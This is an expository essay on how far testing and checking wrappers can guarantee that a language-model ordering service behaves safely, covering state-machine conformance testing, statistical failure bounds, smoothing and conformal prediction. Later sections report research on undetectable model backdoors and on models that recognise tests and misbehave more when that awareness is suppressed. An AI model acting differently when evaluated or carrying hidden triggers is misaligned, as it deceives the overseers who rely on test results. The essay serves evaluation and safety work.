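Some caution about the results is reasonable, partly because ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, the company Xiao and Liu belong to. A language model helped write the contracts, but people reviewed them before use, so the experiments don't show how well fully automatic contracts would work.

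### How much must the model still do?

A checking wrapper reduces what the system needs from its model, and one can calculate by how much. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues show how in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), with a case study of an aircraft that uses a neural network to interpret camera images. They leave the network out of the analysis and compute which sequences of network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. The result is the weakest assumption on the network, because it admits every network with which the system would be safe. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against this assumption while the system runs.

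For a wrapper that calls a model once per order, the weakest assumption is easy to write down. For each utterance *u*, let

```
W(u)  =  all texts t for which Q(u, post(u, t)) holds
```

The composite satisfies Q if and only if the model answers every *u* with a text in W(*u*). With a format adapter, W(*u*) contains only texts that translate into a correct reply, so correctness depends entirely on the model. If the contract permits refusals and the wrapper can check all of Q, W(*u*) contains every text, so the composite satisfies Q whatever the model returns.

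For the rule that the service must never accept an item containing an allergen the customer has named, the weakest assumption depends on where the wrapper gets its information:

| Wrapper | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Format adapter | never accept an order with such an item |
| Check against boxes that the customer ticked | nothing, as far as ticked allergens are concerned |
| Check against allergens that the model extracts from the sentence | for every such item it accepts, extract at least one of the named allergens in it |

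If the model extracts the allergens, the wrapper certifies only that the order agrees with the model's own list, which may be empty, as may the field for stated constraints in Li's format. Schneider requires that a monitor's input be correct and complete and that the monitored program be unable to interfere with the monitor, but a model that extracts the allergens writes part of the monitor's input.

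Extraction may still catch many mistakes, but probably fewer than it would if the model's mistakes were independent. Suppose the model misses a stated allergy in 5% of extractions and accepts a conflicting item in 15% of orders. If the two mistakes were independent, both would happen in 0.75% of orders. If the model makes both because it doesn't connect "lactose" with cheese sauce, both could happen in as many as 5% of orders. A different model might share fewer of these mistakes, but the developers would have to measure how many.

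## Can testing from outside supply the missing guarantee?

Developers measure a model's mistakes by sending it inputs and recording the replies. These tests give direct evidence only about the inputs tried. For some simple black boxes, however, a finite number of tests can establish how the box behaves on infinitely many inputs.

### Fourteen tests for a four-state machine

Conformance testing compares a black box, called the implementation, with a specification written as a finite state machine. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s, and *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1996) surveys the results.

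No finite set of tests can guarantee that the box follows its specification without some assumption about the box. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty box can follow the specification for N inputs and depart from it afterwards. Testers therefore usually assume a limit on the number of states the box has, where a state is whatever the box retains from earlier inputs that can affect its later outputs.

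Under that assumption, the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow found independently in the 1970s, produces a complete set of tests. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a machine that reads words made of the letters `a` and `b`, and accepts those whose last letter but one is `a`. The machine has four states. The tester needs two sets of words:

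- C contains the empty word, `a`, `aa` and `ab`, which between them take the machine to each of its four states;
- W contains the empty word and `a`, which tell the states apart. After `ab` and after `aa` the machine accepts, for example, but one more `a` makes it reject in the first case and accept in the second.

To allow for up to k states more than the specification has, the tester tries every word of this form:

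```
(word from C) (at most k + 1 arbitrary letters) (word from W)
```

With no extra states, this gives 14 different words. If the black box has at most four states and answers correctly on these 14, it answers correctly on every word. The part from C reaches a state, the next letter triggers a transition out of it, and the part from W checks that the transition led to the right state.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. In this example, k extra states require 15 · 2ᵏ − 1 test words, so ten require 15,359 and twenty require almost 16 million. *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2006) explains that, in general, k extra states multiply the work by dᵏ if the box has d possible inputs.

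### A lock with a million codes

A better method cannot avoid this growth. Edward Moore showed why in 1956 with a machine that works like a combination lock, and *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses it to prove a lower bound. Suppose the lock has ten symbols and a six-symbol code, which requires seven states. The right symbol moves the lock one step forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. After the complete code, the lock accepts no further input. There are one million (10⁶) possible codes.

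Suppose a tester has pressed fewer than a million keys, and the box has accepted every one. Each key press completes at most one six-symbol sequence, so at least one sequence has not yet occurred. A lock with that code would have responded in the same way so far, so the tester cannot rule it out. Anyone who knows the code can make the box lock up with six key presses. A code one symbol longer would multiply the tester's work by ten.

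A restaurant may care much more about allergies than about sizes, but Peled and colleagues proved that testing a single requirement is, in the worst case, as hard as testing a whole specification. They also developed methods that may find an error sooner. These methods build a model of the box from the tests so far, search that model for violations, and try any they find on the box. A violation confirmed on the box shows that it fails the requirement. If the search finds nothing, the tester still has to cover the remaining possibilities.

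### Why nobody has a useful bound for a language model

Peled and colleagues also assume that the tester can reset the box, knows all its possible inputs, and gets the same response whenever the box is in the same state. A language model nearly meets the first two assumptions, since a tester can start a new conversation and usually knows the vocabulary. Sampling violates the third, but Yannakakis notes that repeating a test, with a reliable reset each time, finds a random fault with probability approaching 1. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to non-deterministic machines.

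The limit on the number of states is a greater obstacle. Vaandrager and Melse observe that even for ordinary software there is typically no sensible way to set a small limit, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. In a language model, everything in the conversation so far can affect the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of only twenty tokens. Many of these must have the same effect on what follows, but nobody has a method for establishing how many distinct states remain.

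A tester could instead treat a whole order as one input. The ordering service then needs only the two states of its interface automaton, but it has as many inputs as there are sentences, and the W-method requires testing every input in every state.

Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that the specification's own test sequences already reach. This assumption suits ordinary software better and allows the number of states to be very large. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, are complete under it too. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with k. If a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of six tokens, there are 10³⁰ sequences to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic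 assumptions, that some models can have hidden behaviour that no efficient querying will find.

### Three hundred clean orders

Testers can settle for less than certainty about every input and estimate how often the service fails. Suppose it fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest failure rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

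```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

In Li's test, GPT-OSS accepted no unsafe orders out of 300 when the provider enforced the schema, so the upper bound on its rate of unsafe acceptances is about 1%. A restaurant with 500 similar orders a day could have up to five unsafe acceptances a day without contradicting the test. When the schema was only in the prompt, the model accepted one unsafe order, which raises the bound to about 1.6%. A difference of one order gives little reason to believe that enforcement made this model safer.

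The 1% bound also depends on Li's mix of orders. Most of the 300 orders do not involve an allergy, and only 30 conflict with one. For a customer whose order conflicts with an allergy, the relevant result is no unsafe acceptances in 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because Li generated the orders as paraphrases of hand-written templates. A model that handles one paraphrase correctly will probably handle the next, so 30 paraphrases give less evidence than 30 independent orders.

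Li also ran each order once in each mode, at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to choose the most likely token every time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows that random failures still occur at this setting, reporting safety failures in about 5.5% of repeated runs of fixed prompts. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three runs in a row 84% of the time.

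### Three million clean orders

If the target is one failure in a million, the same formula requires about three million trials without a failure. Somebody or something also has to check each reply. A person taking one minute per reply would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

A service that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of one in a million, would also have only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million.

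Automatic checking makes large tests possible, but even those tests can still be too small. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on question templates and took a majority vote over several answers. With eight answers per vote, GPT-OSS-20B had no failures on four of the templates within a budget of 100,000 evaluations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had none on five. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. But 100,000 evaluations without a failure only give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in 100,000, so establishing five nines would take 300,000.

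In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defends tests of moderate size for common failures. A run of 299 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. A clean run of moderate size hardly changes what a tester should believe about rarer failures. Suppose a tester thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

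Kaur also shows that well-chosen attacks can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials in the comparison above. But those two percentages are hard to know. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

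### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound applies to real customers only if their orders resemble the test orders. Suppose one customer in 10,000 uses a phrase that always makes the service miss an allergy. A test of 300 random orders has a 3% chance of including that phrase. The phrase barely affects the average failure rate, but the service fails every customer who uses it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it in every order.

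The model must also stay the same, because the result applies only to the version that produced the replies. At one trial per second, three million trials take five weeks. If the provider then changes the model without changing its name, the developers have no clean trials of the new version.

Finally, the model must not behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all twelve models it examined could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that recognising a test has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

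### Stability: randomised and denoised smoothing

Some wrappers come with theorems about probability that hold for a very wide range of models. One example concerns image classifiers, which can change their answer when somebody alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Suppose a canteen's till photographs each tray and a model names the dish. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a wrapper that here would add random noise to the photograph, run the model on the result, repeat both steps many times and return the most common answer.

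If the model gives one answer with probability at least p under the noise, and p is more than 1/2, then the most common answer stays the same for every photograph within the distance

```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

of the original. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The wrapper has to estimate p, and it can use the 3/n bound again to do so. It first picks a candidate dish by running the model on a few noisy copies of the photograph, then runs the model on fresh copies. If the model outputs the candidate for all of 1,000 fresh copies, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 2.7σ. The trays don't have to resemble any test set, because the wrapper generates the noise itself and certifies each photograph separately, but the model must not change between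 calls.

The certificate covers only stability, so a wrong answer can be certified. A model that calls every dish "soup" is perfectly stable. If a model mistakes satay noodles for vegetable noodles, smoothing may certify that no small change to the photograph will alter the answer, but relying on that answer would still be dangerous for a customer with a peanut allergy.

Most models perform badly on noisy photographs unless their developers trained them on noise, so p and R are often small. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues put a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, and applied the method to commercial image services that they could only query. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one model. The denoiser can increase the certified distance, but the certificate still covers only stability.

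### Coverage: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer describe in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For the ordering service, a simple version with a target of 90% works as follows:

1. Collect 999 past orders for which somebody has determined the correct status.
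2. For each order, sample twenty replies from the model. The order's score is the share of replies whose status differs from the correct one.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n orders and an allowed error rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new order, sample twenty replies again. Return every status that would have a score no higher than the threshold.

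If the new order and the 999 old ones come from the same source, so that their sequence carries no information, the set contains the correct status with probability at least 90%. This holds however good or bad the model is. The 90% is an average over customers and over the possible choices of past orders.

Suppose the model always returns `accepted`, and 5% of orders should get one of the other two statuses. The score is 0 for orders the service should accept and 1 for the rest. The threshold is almost certain to be 0, so the wrapper returns only `accepted` for every new order. That answer is right for 95% of orders, so the coverage guarantee holds, but it is wrong for every customer whose order conflicts with an allergy.

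If 20% of orders should get another status, the threshold will almost certainly be 1. The set then always contains all three statuses, including the correct one, so the till cannot use it to decide whether to charge the customer.

### Frequency: contracts with success probabilities

Leoveanu-Condrei's contracts for language models attach a success probability to a precondition and a postcondition. The developer runs the component N times and counts the runs in which every condition passes:

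```
P_succ = (runs in which all conditions pass) / N
```

This is a measured frequency, so it has the same limits as any other test result. If all 300 runs pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again about 1%, provided the runs are independent and resemble later use.

To simplify reporting, Leoveanu-Condrei also groups the conditions into families and multiplies the families' success rates as if they were independent. If two families each pass 80% of the time, the product is 64%. The true rate at which both pass could be anywhere from 60%, if they never fail together, to 80%, if they always fail together.

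The number also covers only the conditions that the programmer chose to check, so a component with a high success probability may still get many orders wrong. A high success probability also doesn't mean that the wrapper blocks the failures it detects. When a contract fails, this system can return the raw output anyway or substitute a default of the right type. Returning the raw output gives up the guarantee that a checking wrapper provides by refusing replies that fail the contract.

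### What access to the model's internals could add

Developers who hold the model's weights can keep the tested version and investigate whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identified internal activity associated with test awareness in open-weight models, then strengthened or weakened it while measuring performance on safety tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the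 model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. A tester who can only send queries would have missed that difference. With internal access, the restaurant's developers could run the same 300 orders with test awareness suppressed and get a more realistic failure rate, but they would still have tried only 300 orders.
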